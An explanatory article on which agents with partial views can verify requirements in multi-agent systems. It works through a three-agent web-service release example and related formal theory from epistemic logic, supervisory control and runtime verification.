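# Verification by agents with partial views in multi-agent systems

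## Background: a team, its shared state and what each agent sees

A multi-agent system is a group of agents (people, programs or both) that work on something they share, such as a software release, a hospital patient or a fleet of delivery robots. Verifying the system means finding out whether it meets its requirements. Any competent agent could do this if it saw the whole system, but each agent usually sees only part of it. A single agent can then check some requirements alone, others require several agents to combine what they see, and no one on the team can check the rest.

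In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) pointed out that designers usually state a distributed system's tasks in terms of its global behaviour, although each processor can act only on local information. A team that signs off its own work has the same problem, because its goal concerns the whole system but each agent signs off based only on what it sees.

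### Three agents release a web service

In a hypothetical example, three agents release a web service. The Coder writes the program, the Tester runs a test suite on some version of it, and the Deployer puts a version on the public servers and configures them.

The *state* is everything about the shared system at a given moment that could matter to the goal. For this release, it has six parts.

| Part of the state | Symbol | Possible values | Who sees it |
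|---|---|---|---|
| Source version | s | 1, 2 or 3 | Coder |
| Tested version | t | 1, 2 or 3 | Tester |
| Test result | r | 1 (passed) or 0 (failed) | Tester |
| Deployed version | d | 1, 2 or 3 | Deployer |
| Encryption setting | e | 1 (on) or 0 (off) | Deployer |
| Copy of user data in outside hands | c | 1 (exists) or 0 (none) | None of the three |

The limit of three versions is there only to keep the counting easy. It gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 216 possible states.

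An agent's *view* is the part of the state it sees. Suppose the Coder is on version 3, the Tester has tested version 2 and it passed, the Deployer has put version 2 on the servers with encryption on, and nobody outside has a copy of the user data. The Coder's view of that state is "3", the Tester's is "2, passed" and the Deployer's is "2, on". These three views don't overlap, but the definitions allow views to overlap, and in many teams they do.

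A *requirement* is a condition on the state. The release has four:

- **R1:** the tests passed (r = 1).
- **R2:** encryption is on (e = 1).
- **R3:** the deployed version is the tested version (d = t).
- **R4:** no outside party holds a copy of user data (c = 0).

Each requirement k can be treated as the set O_k of all states in which it holds. R1, R2 and R4 each hold in 108 of the 216 states, and R3 holds in 72. The *goal* is to meet all four requirements, so the team has reached it only in the nine states that belong to all four sets, including the state described two paragraphs ago.

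R1 is of little use without R3. If the Tester passed version 2 and the Deployer put version 3 on the servers, R1 holds, but the public is running a program that nobody has tested. The source version appears in none of the four requirements, but it belongs in the state because the next version to reach the Tester comes from it, so a change in it can affect a later release.

In a *check*, an agent looks at its view and gives a verdict on a requirement: "met", "not met" or, if the evidence is inconclusive, "unknown".

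### When two states look the same

The example above describes state A. State B is the same except that encryption is off. The Deployer sees a difference between the two, but the Coder still sees "3" and the Tester still sees "2, passed". State C is the same as A except that somebody outside has copied the user database. All three agents have the same view in C as in A.

Let P_i x be agent i's view of state x. Two states x and y are *indistinguishable* to agent i when its views of them are identical, that is, when P_i x = P_i y.

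The agent must therefore give both states the same verdict. A check is a rule f that turns a view into a verdict, so the verdict is f(P_i x) in state x and f(P_i y) in state y. If the two views are equal, f has the same input and produces the same output, however intelligent the agent is and however long it thinks. Tossing a coin doesn't help the agent tell the states apart, because the toss doesn't depend on the state. The agent may give different verdicts on different occasions, but each verdict has the same probability in both states.

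Each agent's view therefore sorts the 216 states into groups of states the agent cannot tell apart. The Coder has three groups of 72 states, one for each source version. The Tester and the Deployer each have six groups of 36. For any requirement, an agent must give the same verdict in every state of a group, however much those states differ.

The same principle applies to actions as well as judgements. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each observe their own private variables and some of the variables of their surroundings. The three views of the web service work the same way. In the paper, an agent's strategy must be "uniform", meaning that it prescribes the same action in any two states the agent cannot tell apart. According to the review *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking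 for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), this is the usual way to model limited information in the field.

How many states an agent can tell apart depends on what the modeller includes in its view. The views in the web-service example are snapshots. A Tester that remembers yesterday's failed run can distinguish more states than one that sees only today's result. Halpern and Moses allow for memory by making a processor's view depend on its history, which consists of its initial state, the messages it has sent and received, and its clock readings if it has a clock. The richest view they consider is the complete history, which allows the finest distinctions. In a snapshot model, the modeller can get the same effect by adding the agent's records to the state and letting the agent see them.

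A view also limits what an agent can conclude, and real agents often conclude less than their view allows. Halpern and Moses treat a processor as knowing everything that follows from its view, even if it hasn't computed it. Suppose the Coder could see the full text of the program instead of a version number. That text may well determine whether the program can ever crash, but the Coder may still fail to work it out. Indistinguishability describes a different failure, in which the view lacks the necessary evidence and more reasoning wouldn't help.

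### Collective Counterfactual Planning

In August 2026, Chainarong Amornbunchornvej, a researcher at Thailand's National Electronics and Computer Technology Center, introduced a formal model of who can verify what, called "Collective Counterfactual Planning". The model is also meant to explain how groups finish projects that no member could plan, carry out and verify alone. "Counterfactual" refers to the moves that each agent can imagine making from the current state.

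The model represents the state as a point x in a *task space* with n dimensions, and each agent as a subspace of that space, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Agent i's view, P_i x, is the orthogonal projection of x onto its subspace, which is the point of the subspace nearest to x. The projection discards the part of x at right angles to the subspace. For the web service, the task space has six dimensions and the state is x = (s, t, r, d, e, c). The Tester's view is (0, t, r, 0, 0, 0). The zeros mark components the Tester doesn't see, so the zero in place of d doesn't mean that version 0 is deployed.

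Subspaces can also lie at an angle to the coordinate axes, which makes the model more general than a table of which agent sees which item. For example, if an agent sees only the combined cost of two services, its subspace is the line through (1, 1). The costs (3, 5) and (4, 4) both project to (4, 4) on that line, so the agent cannot distinguish an uneven split from an even one. In general, two states x and y are indistinguishable to agent i exactly when P_i(x − y) = 0, meaning that their difference lies entirely in directions the agent does not see.

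The goal is a conjunction of requirements. Each requirement is a set O_k of points, and the team has to reach a point that lies in all of these sets. The four requirements of the web service are linear equations: r = 1, e = 1, d − t = 0 and c = 0. Each agent perceives the state, thinks of moves, agrees to take part in them and inspects the result only through its own projection. An agent is a *qualified checker* for a requirement if its view determines, in every possible state, whether that requirement holds. A team has *coverage* when every requirement of its goal has at least one qualified checker.

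In one of Amornbunchornvej's examples, the team's state has two coordinates, and each of two agents sees a projection of it. Agent 1 sees only the first coordinate and agent 2 only the second. The team starts at (0, 0) and wants to reach (1, 0). Agent 1 has just one move, a push at 20 degrees to the first axis, which takes the team to about (1, 0.36). Agent 2, which had nothing to correct at the start, now sees that the second coordinate is off and brings it back to zero, so the team reaches its goal. Agent 2 made the final move but can't distinguish the finish from the start, because the coordinate it sees is 0 at both.

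Agents in the model also decline to take part in steps they do not understand well enough. The simpler of two consent rules measures understanding as the share of a move's squared length that lies inside the agent's subspace. In the example, this share is about 0.88 for agent 1's slanted push, above the 0.8 that agent 1 requires.

An earlier paper, *Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025), also uses linear algebra. It represents each agent's way of evaluating things as a vector space and communication as a linear map from one agent's space to another's. The recipient cannot understand whatever the map sends to zero. Amornbunchornvej justifies linearity as a first approximation to smoother and more complicated maps, and leaves a fully nonlinear treatment for later. Linearity restricts the geometry, but the argument about equal views and equal verdicts works for any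 function from states to views, including the plain table for the web service.

Amornbunchornvej's agents are limited in what they can represent, while the three agents of the web service are limited in what they can access. The former lack the concepts for some aspects of the task, much as a lawyer may look at a wiring diagram and learn nothing from it. The mathematics is the same for both as long as a check uses only P_i x, but the remedies differ. A password fixes a lack of access, whereas a lack of concepts requires training or a new colleague.

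The model deliberately leaves out a lot. Its agents are truthful and share the same goal, so the Deployer never falsely claims that encryption is on to get a release out sooner. Their views are fixed, which restricts the model to collaborations too short for the members to teach one another. The requirements and the subspaces are public, so everyone knows who sees what, but each agent's threshold for consent is private.

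The work is a single-author preprint. Its theorems come with proofs, and the accompanying code checks the worked examples and runs simulations on artificial teams. The first run of the code contradicted a draft claim about how two rules for giving consent compare. There are no data from real teams, and Amornbunchornvej calls the claims "face-valid, not validated", so whether real teams fail by these mechanisms is an open empirical question. This matters less for verification, because the step from equal views to equal verdicts is elementary and older than the model. But there is no evidence for the further suggestion that gaps of this kind explain much of what goes wrong when real groups try to finish their work.

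### Checkers inside the system

Agents with partial views are a familiar topic in formal verification, where the checker is usually outside the system. He and colleagues analyse model checking, in which a program receives a description of the entire system, including the hidden parts, and determines what agents with limited views could achieve in it. The difficulty for an outside checker is the amount of computation, because a description with n yes-or-no variables can represent as many as 2^n states. In a team that verifies its own work, the agents are the checkers, and more computing power cannot help an agent tell a good case from a bad one if its view is the same in both.

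A human who supervises AI agents is also a checker with a partial view, so this subject overlaps with *scalable oversight*, the study of methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully see or judge unaided. Definitions in that field tend to stress ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An earlier definition by Amodei and colleagues, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents alongside it, emphasizes making good use of limited human oversight. This fits the web service example better, because a supervisor with an hour to review a week of work will see only some of it. That supervisor might be a better engineer than any of the three agents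 and still not know which version is running on the servers.

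## Which agents can check a given requirement

The Deployer can check R2 and the Coder can't, because only the Deployer's view changes when someone switches encryption off. Amornbunchornvej builds the exact definition of a qualified checker on this comparison. Agent i is qualified for a requirement O_k if, for every pair of states x and y:

> if P_i x = P_i y, then x and y are both in O_k or both outside it.

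An agent is not qualified to check a requirement if two states look the same to it but the requirement holds in only one of them. Qualification depends on both the agent and the requirement, so the Deployer can be qualified for R2 but not for R1, and an agent can be qualified for some requirements without seeing the whole state.

### The definition as a check

The same condition has a second form:

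> O_k = P_i⁻¹(P_i O_k)

Here P_i O_k is the set of views that agent i can have when the requirement holds, and P_i⁻¹ of a set of views is the set of all states that produce one of them. The right-hand side is therefore the set of states that look to agent i like some state that meets the requirement. This set always contains O_k, because every state looks like itself, and the equation holds when the set contains no other states.

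The two forms are equivalent. If the agent is qualified, any x that looks like some y in O_k is also in O_k, so the right-hand side has no members outside O_k. Conversely, if the equation holds, any x that looks like some y in O_k belongs to the right-hand side and hence to O_k.

The second form also shows how to do the check. The agent answers "met" if its view is in the set P_i O_k and "not met" otherwise. Amornbunchornvej calls this check "sound and complete". It is complete because every state that meets the requirement produces a view in the set. It is sound, meaning that every "met" is correct, because for a qualified agent no other state produces such a view. An unqualified agent that follows the same rule also answers "met" for every state that meets the requirement, but it does so for some other states too, so its check is complete but not sound.

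### Sorting states by view

When the number of states is finite, anyone with a description of the system can find the qualified checkers by sorting:

1. List every possible state and work out the agent's view of it.
2. Put states with the same view into one group.
3. Mark each state "yes" or "no", depending on whether it meets the requirement.
4. Look for a group with mixed answers. If there is none, the agent is qualified. If there is one, any "yes" and any "no" from it are a pair of states that the agent would have to tell apart and can't.

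In the web service, the Tester has six groups of 36 states each. For R1 (the tests passed), three groups are all "yes" and three are all "no", so the Tester is qualified to check it. For R3 (the deployed version is the tested version), each group contains one tested version and all three deployed versions, so each has 12 "yes" and 24 "no" states. The Deployer's groups split the same way on R3. R4 (no outside copy of user data) splits every group of every agent in half.

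For each agent, the table shows how many states look to that agent like a state that meets the requirement. An agent is qualified to check the requirement when this number equals the number of states that actually meet it.

| Requirement | States that meet it | Coder | Tester | Deployer | Qualified checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: tests passed | 108 | 216 | 108 | 216 | Tester |
| R2: encryption on | 108 | 216 | 216 | 108 | Deployer |
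| R3: deployed = tested | 72 | 216 | 216 | 216 | None |
| R4: no outside copy | 108 | 216 | 216 | 216 | None |

A program can sometimes decide whether an agent can check a requirement even when the system has infinitely many possible histories. *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021) describes a system by the set L of event sequences it can produce and the subset K of good ones. An observer sees each sequence without the events invisible to it. The paper's condition is for several observers, but with only one it is the definition above, applied to histories. If finite automata with p and m states recognise L and K respectively, a program can decide the question for one observer in time at most proportional to p³m².

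Tripakis and Rudie also construct the checker. It follows the visible events and tracks whether any good histories fit them and whether any bad ones do. It outputs Y if only good histories fit, N if only bad ones do, and U, for unknown, if both kinds do. Building the checker may take much longer than deciding whether the observer is qualified, and Tripakis and Rudie suspect that it can't be done in polynomial time.

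### Requirements written as linear equations

The task space in Amornbunchornvej's model has infinitely many points, so sorting doesn't work there either. But many requirements have the form ⟨a, x⟩ = b, where ⟨a, x⟩ is the weighted sum a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. Agent i is qualified to check such a requirement exactly when the weight vector a lies in V_i, the subspace that the agent sees.

Suppose a lies in V_i. The part of x that the agent doesn't see is orthogonal to V_i, and therefore to a, so it contributes nothing to the sum. Hence ⟨a, x⟩ = ⟨a, P_i x⟩, and the agent can compute the sum from its view.

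Now suppose a does not lie in V_i. Then a has a part that the agent can't see, z = a − P_i a, and z isn't zero. Take any state x that meets the requirement and move it to x + z. The agent's view doesn't change, because P_i z = 0. But z is at right angles to P_i a, so

> ⟨a, x + z⟩ = ⟨a, x⟩ + ⟨a, z⟩ = b + ‖z‖²

and ‖z‖² is greater than zero. The new state breaks the requirement and looks the same as the old one, so the agent isn't qualified. Amornbunchornvej uses the same move, along a direction that nobody on the team sees, to prove that some requirements have no qualified checker at all.

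For R3 (d − t = 0), the vector a is (0, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0). The Tester sees the tested version's entry, −1, but not the deployed version's entry, 1. Moving along the unseen part of a replaces version 2 on the servers with version 3, while the Tester still sees "2, passed".

An agent can also be qualified without seeing any of the requirement's items individually. The agent from the earlier example that sees only the combined cost of two services has the line through (1, 1) as its subspace. It is qualified for "the total is 8", where a = (1, 1), although it knows neither cost. It isn't qualified for "the first service costs 3", where a = (1, 0) and the unseen part is (½, −½). Adding the unseen part to the costs (3, 5) gives (3.5, 4.5), which breaks the requirement but leaves the total that the agent sees at 8.

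*Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (Darouach, 2026) gives the matrix form of this test as a standard fact, with a short proof. The agent's measurements are the rows of one matrix, and the quantities to be determined are the rows of another. The measurements determine those quantities exactly when stacking the second matrix under the first doesn't raise the rank, which is the number of independent rows. The Tester's matrix has two rows, one for t and one for r. Adding the row for R1 leaves the rank at 2, and adding the row for R3 raises it to 3.

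The test also works for inequalities such as ⟨a, x⟩ ≤ b. If a isn't in V_i, moving x far enough along z takes ⟨a, x⟩ past any limit. Amornbunchornvej notes that for some requirements of arbitrary shape there may be no algorithm for deciding which agents are qualified, and limits the computational claims to cases where there is one, mainly linear equations and inequalities.

The proof assumes that every point of the space is a possible state. Suppose that r and e can only be 0 or 1, and that an agent sees a gauge showing 2r + e. For the requirement r + e = 2, the agent fails the linear test because (1, 1) isn't a multiple of (2, 1). But each of the readings 0, 1, 2 and 3 corresponds to exactly one combination of r and e, so the agent can work out both values and check the requirement. When only some points are possible, an agent that passes the linear test is still qualified, but one that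 fails may be qualified too, and only the sorting procedure shows whether it is.

### Requirements that hold always or never

In the web service, the requirement "the deployed version is 1, 2 or 3" holds in every state, so every agent is qualified to check it, even one that sees nothing. Every agent is also qualified to check a requirement that can never hold, because the correct answer is always "not met". The linear test gives the same result, because both kinds of requirement have a = 0 and the zero vector lies in every subspace.

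An agent that looks at nothing can still count as a checker, odd as that sounds, because the definition requires only that its verdict always be right. This matters more when it depends on what the modeller allowed to vary. If the model fixes the text of version 3, then "version 3 never crashes" is true in every state or false in every state, so by the definition any agent can check it, even one with no idea how to find out whether it is true. If the model lets the text vary, an agent has to see something of the text to qualify.

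### What memory adds

Memory splits an agent's groups into smaller ones, and if all the answers in a group agree, they still agree after the split. So an agent with memory can check everything it could check without memory, and often more. For example, a Deployer that sees only the current setting can't check "encryption has been on without a break since the release", but one that keeps a log can.

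Control theorists study this gain under the name *functional observability*. *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability* (Montanari, Duan and Motter, 2024) defines a quantity as functionally observable if a record of the system's inputs and outputs over some finite time is always enough to determine the quantity's initial value. *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (2025) gives a version that does not assume linearity, in which two different values of the quantity can never occur with the same output record. This is the idea of a qualified checker, applied to a record instead of a single view.

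For a linear system with dynamics ẋ = Ax and output Cx, the record gives the observer more rows than those of C. The output's rate of change supplies the rows of CA, and higher derivatives supply the rest, up to CAⁿ⁻¹. Darouach shows that the rank test then applies to the whole stack. *Unified Eigenvalue-Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (2026) reaches the same condition by calling a quantity observable when it stays the same as the state moves in directions that never affect the output.

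Suppose a delivery robot moves at constant speed and a camera shows only its position. An observer can tell whether the robot is standing still from two pictures taken at different times, but not from one.

Observing a system for longer doesn't always help. Montanari and colleagues give an example with three variables, which can be interpreted as position, speed and constant acceleration. The observer sees only the acceleration, which never changes, so the speed remains unknown no matter how long the observer watches. They use the example to show that a quicker test, based on the eigenvalues of A, can wrongly pass a system.

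How much an agent can learn from past readings also depends on whether it knows how the state changes. In one of Darouach's examples, two sensors measure a system whose state has three components. Without disturbances, the sensor record would determine all three. But an unknown disturbance that affects both the system and one of the sensors can keep both readings at zero while all three components are nonzero.

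### Known regularities

Agents often rely on facts about which states occur. Suppose an automated pipeline always deploys the tested build, and the requirement is "the public is running a version that passed its tests", meaning d = t and r = 1. No agent is qualified to check this over all 216 states, but the Tester is qualified over the 72 states in which d = t, because it only has to look at the test result.

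In general, let L be the set of states that an agent treats as possible. The agent is qualified relative to L if any two states in L that look alike to it get the same answer. A smaller L has fewer pairs that could get different answers, so the agent can qualify more easily. The same principle applies to knowledge in general in the chapter *A Model for Knowledge*, where an agent knows more the fewer worlds it considers possible.

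The Tester can be wrong when the regularity breaks. If an engineer fixes an urgent bug by putting version 3 on the servers by hand, the Tester still sees "2, passed" and reports that the requirement is met. Only 36 of the 108 states in which the Tester would report this actually meet the requirement. R3 holds in all of the 72 states where the pipeline works, so if we assume that it works, every agent is qualified to check R3, even the Coder, who sees neither version number. But R3 is the check on the pipeline itself, so under this assumption it can't detect a failure.

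Amornbunchornvej's definition ranges over every point of the task space, so regularities of this kind don't make any agent qualified. This is sensible for verification, because checks are largely meant to catch regularities that have failed. There is also a case for a smaller L. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) studies a related condition for controllers and suggests leaving out behaviour that the control already prevents. This is reasonable as long as someone has checked that the control works, but in the web service that would mean checking R3, which no agent is qualified to do.

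Every model relies on some regularities. *A Model for Knowledge* describes an agent who knows that it is sunny in San Francisco because he is walking there, and adds that this assumes he isn't hallucinating. The 2026 definition similarly assumes that the agent's view is an accurate projection of the state. If the Tester's screen can show "passed" after a failed run, the display and the result are separate parts of the state. The Tester sees only the display, so is no longer qualified for R1.

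### Older versions of the idea

The groups of look-alike states don't overlap and together contain every state, so they form what game theorists and logicians call an *information partition*. An agent is qualified for O_k exactly when O_k is a union of whole groups, or *measurable* with respect to the agent's partition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge*, agents' private information fixes in advance what they can know, and the actual state then determines what they do know. Whether an agent is qualified is also fixed in advance, because it depends on the agent's partition and not on the actual state.

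Supervisory control, the theory of steering systems that move from event to event, has a closer match. There, a set K of event sequences is *normal* if

> K = P⁻¹(P K) ∩ L

where L is the set of sequences the system can produce and P strikes out the events the supervisor can't see. This is the second form of the definition of a qualified checker, relative to L. *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2019) credits normality to Lin and Wonham in 1988. The usual version, given by Komenda and Masopust (2023), in *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation*, applies the equation to all beginnings of the sequences in K, since a supervisor has to act before a sequence is complete.

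Supervisors can often work with a condition weaker than normality, because they can prevent an event without being able to see it. Suppose the Deployer can block all copying of the user database but can't see whether anyone has copied it. It can ensure that R4 holds by blocking copying from the start, even though it can't check R4. Cai and colleagues point out that normality rules out this kind of control, which is one reason they look for a weaker condition. Normality is still the right condition for an agent that only inspects.

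The theory also offers a way to repair a requirement that an agent can't check. Su's *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* gives a formula for the largest normal part of any K, which removes every sequence that looks to the agent like a bad one. The same method works for states. For example, the requirement that the servers run at least as new a version as the tested one, d ≥ t, holds in 144 of the 216 states. The Deployer can't check it, because with version 1 or 2 on the servers the answer depends on t, which it can't see. Removing every state that looks to the Deployer like a bad one leaves the requirement d = 3. The Deployer can check this stricter requirement, but it excludes 72 states that met the original one.

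### Is the definition too strict, or about the wrong thing?

The definition of a qualified checker is all or nothing. The Deployer can confirm d ≥ t whenever version 3 is on the servers, while the Coder can never confirm it, yet neither is a qualified checker. Tripakis and Rudie have a finer notion, in which an agent *can tell* in a given state if no state that looks the same to it has the opposite answer. Whether an agent can tell depends only on its view, so it can answer when its view suffices and say "unknown" otherwise, without ever being wrong. A qualified checker can tell in every state, so it never has to say "unknown". The finer notion matters when different agents can tell in different states. Dealing with a view that fails only in rare states requires probabilities, which the definition doesn't include.

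The other objection is that "qualified" normally refers to skill. Under this definition it depends only on what an agent can see, so an intern who can open the settings page is qualified to check R2 and a cryptographer without access isn't. The definition assumes that the agent can compare its view with P_i O_k, but an agent may see enough and still lack the skill to judge. Being qualified is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an agent to give the right answer in every state.

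## Being able to judge a requirement versus its being met

The Deployer is a qualified checker for R2 (encryption is on) because of what it can see, regardless of whether encryption is on or off. Whether R2 holds depends on what someone did to the server settings. Whether anyone on the team can decide a requirement is therefore a separate question from whether the requirement holds, and all four combinations of answers occur in the web service.

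| | The requirement holds | The requirement fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can decide it** | R2 with encryption on: the Deployer correctly answers "met" | R2 with encryption off: the Deployer correctly answers "not met" |
| **Nobody can decide it** | R4 with no outside copy: the user data is safe, and no agent can tell | R4 with an outside copy: the user data has leaked, and no agent can tell |

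The case in which R4 holds but nobody can tell that it does is easy to overlook because nothing has gone wrong. If the team announces that the data is safe, the announcement is true, but the team would have had the same grounds for making it after a leak.

The team could decide R4 only if its membership or access changed. Amornbunchornvej distinguishes being able to judge a requirement from the requirement being met ("Competence is not completion"). If a new agent could see whether outside copies exist, the team could decide R4, but the data would be no safer than before.

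### Knowing whether and knowing that

In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, an agent *knows that* a requirement is met if it is met in every state that looks to the agent like the actual one. The agent *knows whether* it is met if it is met in all of those states or unmet in all of them. *Knowing Whether* (Fan, Wang and van Ditmarsch, 2013) gives the example of a conference organiser who needs a definite answer, yes or no, about whether the invited participants will come.

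With K for "knows that", Kw for "knows whether" and ¬ for "not", the connection is

> Kw_i φ is equivalent to (K_i φ or K_i ¬φ)

A qualified checker for a requirement O_k is an agent that knows, in every state, whether O_k holds. When encryption is off, the Deployer knows that it is off. The Deployer therefore knows whether encryption is on, but can't know that it is on, because an agent can only know what is true.

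Fan and colleagues also show how to get from one kind of knowledge to the other:

> K_i φ is equivalent to (φ and Kw_i φ)

If φ is true in the actual state and all the look-alike states agree on φ, then φ is true in all of them. The equivalence requires the actual state to be among those the agent considers possible. A Tester that trusts a faulty screen may consider only the wrong result possible. It is then wrong about the result, even though it formally "knows whether" the tests passed because all the states it considers possible agree.

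An agent that knows a requirement holds also knows that anything the requirement implies holds. But a team can't assume that an agent able to check whether a strict requirement holds can also check a looser one. For example, the Deployer always knows whether version 3 is on the servers. If it is (d = 3), the Deployer also knows that the deployed version is at least as new as the tested one (d ≥ t). If version 2 is on the servers, however, the Deployer doesn't know whether d ≥ t.

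An agent can also know whether somebody else knows something. The survey *Beyond knowing that* (2016) gives the pattern "I know whether you know whether p although I do not know whether p". In the 2026 model, for example, everyone knows who sees what, so the Coder knows that the Deployer can decide whether R2 is met, although the Coder does not know whether it is.

Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Multiplayer Games With Incomplete Information for Hyperproperty Verification*, express knowledge by comparing several executions of a system. Agent i knows on execution π₁ that ψ holds if

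> for every execution π₂: if π₁ and π₂ look the same to agent i, then ψ holds on π₂

A *hyperproperty* is a property that relates several executions in this way. Whether ψ holds usually depends on one execution. A complete recording of one release could show that nobody copied the user data, but not whether any agent could tell. Finding that out requires comparing the release with others that could have happened and would have looked the same to the agent.

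A qualified checker for ψ satisfies a similar condition:

> for all executions π₁ and π₂: if they look the same to agent i, then ψ holds on both or on neither

This formula uses only "for all". Beutner and Finkbeiner note that tools can check such formulas very efficiently by composing the system with a copy of itself. The formula "There is an execution on which agent i knows that ψ holds" mixes "there is" with "for all", which makes verification much harder. So it can be easier to establish that an agent can always judge a requirement than that it can ever confirm it.

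### What an unqualified agent's check is worth

An unqualified agent can sometimes know whether a requirement is met, too. The Tester isn't qualified for the earlier requirement that the public is running a version that passed its tests (d = t and r = 1). But if the tests failed, the Tester knows the requirement isn't met, whatever is on the servers.

This works for any agent and any requirement. P_i O_k contains every view the agent can have when the requirement holds, so a view outside that set proves that the requirement fails. A view inside the set shows only that some state meeting the requirement would produce that view, so a Tester that sees "passed" can report only that it found nothing wrong.

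The same reasoning applies to the states that break the requirement. Call the set of them N_k. As with Tripakis and Rudie's checker, the agent's verdict is then

- "met" if its view is in P_i O_k but not in P_i N_k,
- "not met" if its view is in P_i N_k but not in P_i O_k,
- "unknown" if its view is in both.

The table counts the states in which each verdict is correct for some agents of the web service.

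| Requirement | Agent | "met" | "not met" | "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2: encryption on | Deployer | 108 | 108 | 0 |
| d = t and r = 1 | Tester | 0 | 108 | 108 |
| d ≥ t | Deployer | 72 | 0 | 144 |
| R4: no outside copy | Any of the three | 0 | 0 | 216 |

The Tester can reject its requirement but never confirm it, and the Deployer can confirm d ≥ t but never reject it. No agent can confirm or reject R4.

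Single linear equations behave like R4 in Amornbunchornvej's task space. An unqualified agent must always answer "unknown", because moving the state along the unseen part of the weight vector a can give ⟨a, x⟩ any value without changing the agent's view. The agent can reject a requirement only if the requirement has more structure, such as by combining several equations, or some points of the space are impossible.

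Runtime verification, the checking of systems while they run, uses the same three verdicts. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives the example of a system that emits the signal p at every step. A hidden error may occur at some point, after which the system keeps emitting p for a while, with no limit on how long, and then switches to r for good. An observer who sees r knows that there has been an error, but one who has seen only p can never rule one out.

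Bollig also describes a version in which r always appears two steps after the error. In that version, if the observer still sees p at step 10, it can conclude that no error occurred at step 8 or earlier. An inspector who finds no problem has evidence that the requirement was met only to the extent that a problem would have shown up by then.

"Unknown" ("?") is always a safe answer, so a monitor can overuse it. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) therefore requires two properties of a monitor. *Impartiality* means that further observations never reverse a definite verdict, so even a monitor that always answers "?" is impartial. *Anticipation* means that the monitor gives a definite verdict as soon as the observations allow one. The paper also adds a fourth verdict, which monitors that rely on an assumption about the system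 give when the observations contradict it. In terms of views, this happens when an agent has ruled out some states in advance and then gets a view that none of the remaining states could produce.

### From a feasible goal to a validated one

Amornbunchornvej distinguishes three levels of a team's ability to reach its goal. *Geometric feasibility* means that the available moves could add up to the goal, whether or not anyone would think of them or agree to them. *Attainment* means that the agents can think of moves that reach the goal and will carry them out. *Validated completion* also requires coverage, so that qualified checkers can confirm every requirement at the end.

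These levels can differ, as in the two-agent example from the background, where agent 1's slanted push disturbs the coordinate that agent 2 watches. The goal is feasible because a push of length 1/cos 20° ≈ 1.064 by agent 1 and a downward push of length tan 20° ≈ 0.364 by agent 2 add up to exactly (1, 0).

The team can also attain the goal, because agent 1's push meets its consent threshold of 0.8. If the threshold were 0.9, agent 1 would refuse the only move that changes the first coordinate, and the team could not attain the goal even though it would still be feasible.

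Now suppose the state has a third coordinate that neither agent sees, and the goal also requires this coordinate to be 0. It starts at 0 and neither push changes it. The same two steps reach the enlarged goal, but nobody can confirm the third requirement, so the team attains the goal without validated completion.

In the original two-coordinate example, each agent is qualified for one requirement. Their verdicts change as follows.

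| Moment | State | Agent 1: is the first coordinate 1? | Agent 2: is the second coordinate 0? | Goal attained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | Not met | Met | No |
| After agent 1's step | (1, 0.364) | Met | Not met | No |
| After agent 2's step | (1, 0) | Met | Met | Yes |

All six verdicts are correct, but a team can still go wrong by combining verdicts made at different times. If agent 2 inspects at the start and agent 1 inspects after its own step, the team has a correct "met" from a qualified checker for each requirement, but it is at (1, 0.364), which isn't the goal.

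The verdicts have to be about the same state, unless the requirements are *stable*. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, calls a fact stable if it remains true once it becomes true. For example, "the Tester has run the tests at least once" is stable, but "encryption is on" isn't.

Amornbunchornvej's stopping rule avoids the problem by applying every check to one state x:

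> STOP(x) is true when, for every requirement k, some qualified checker i finds that P_i x is in P_i O_k

When a team has coverage, STOP(x) is true exactly when x satisfies the goal. If STOP(x) is true, a qualified checker has answered "met" for each requirement. Such a verdict is always correct, so every requirement holds. Conversely, if every requirement holds in x, each one has a qualified checker because the team has coverage, and that checker will answer "met", so STOP(x) is true.

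Only the converse requires coverage. Without coverage, at least one requirement has no qualified checker to approve it, so STOP is never true. The web service has no qualified checker for R3 or R4, so STOP is false in all 216 states, including the nine that satisfy the goal.

A team might try to get around this by releasing whenever nobody objects. The Tester objects if the tests failed and the Deployer objects if encryption is off, but no agent ever has grounds to object on R3 or R4. The release would then go ahead in 54 states, only nine of which satisfy the goal. Releasing whenever any one agent has no objection would be even worse, because the Coder never sees anything wrong with any requirement and so would approve all 216 states.

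### What an agent must know before it signs off

The usual rule for signing off is "sign only if the goal is attained". Moses proves a general result about such rules, the *knowledge of preconditions principle*. If an agent may perform an action only when some condition holds, it must know that the condition holds whenever it performs the action.

To see why, suppose an agent acts without knowing that the condition holds. Then the condition fails in some possible situation that looks the same to the agent. If the agent's local information determines whether it acts, it also acts in that situation and breaks the rule. Moses calls actions determined in this way "conscious", though they don't require a mind. One of his examples is a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. If it loses contact with the bank, it has to turn away even a rich customer.

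The principle doesn't require the agent to inspect everything itself. In another of Moses's examples, four agents in a row each hold a number, and agent 1 may print only the largest. If each agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received, agent 1 can print the answer after receiving a single message. But if agent 1 thinks there may be a fifth agent, knowing all four numbers isn't enough. Similarly, a release manager can sign off based on other people's checks, but has to know that the list of checks is complete.

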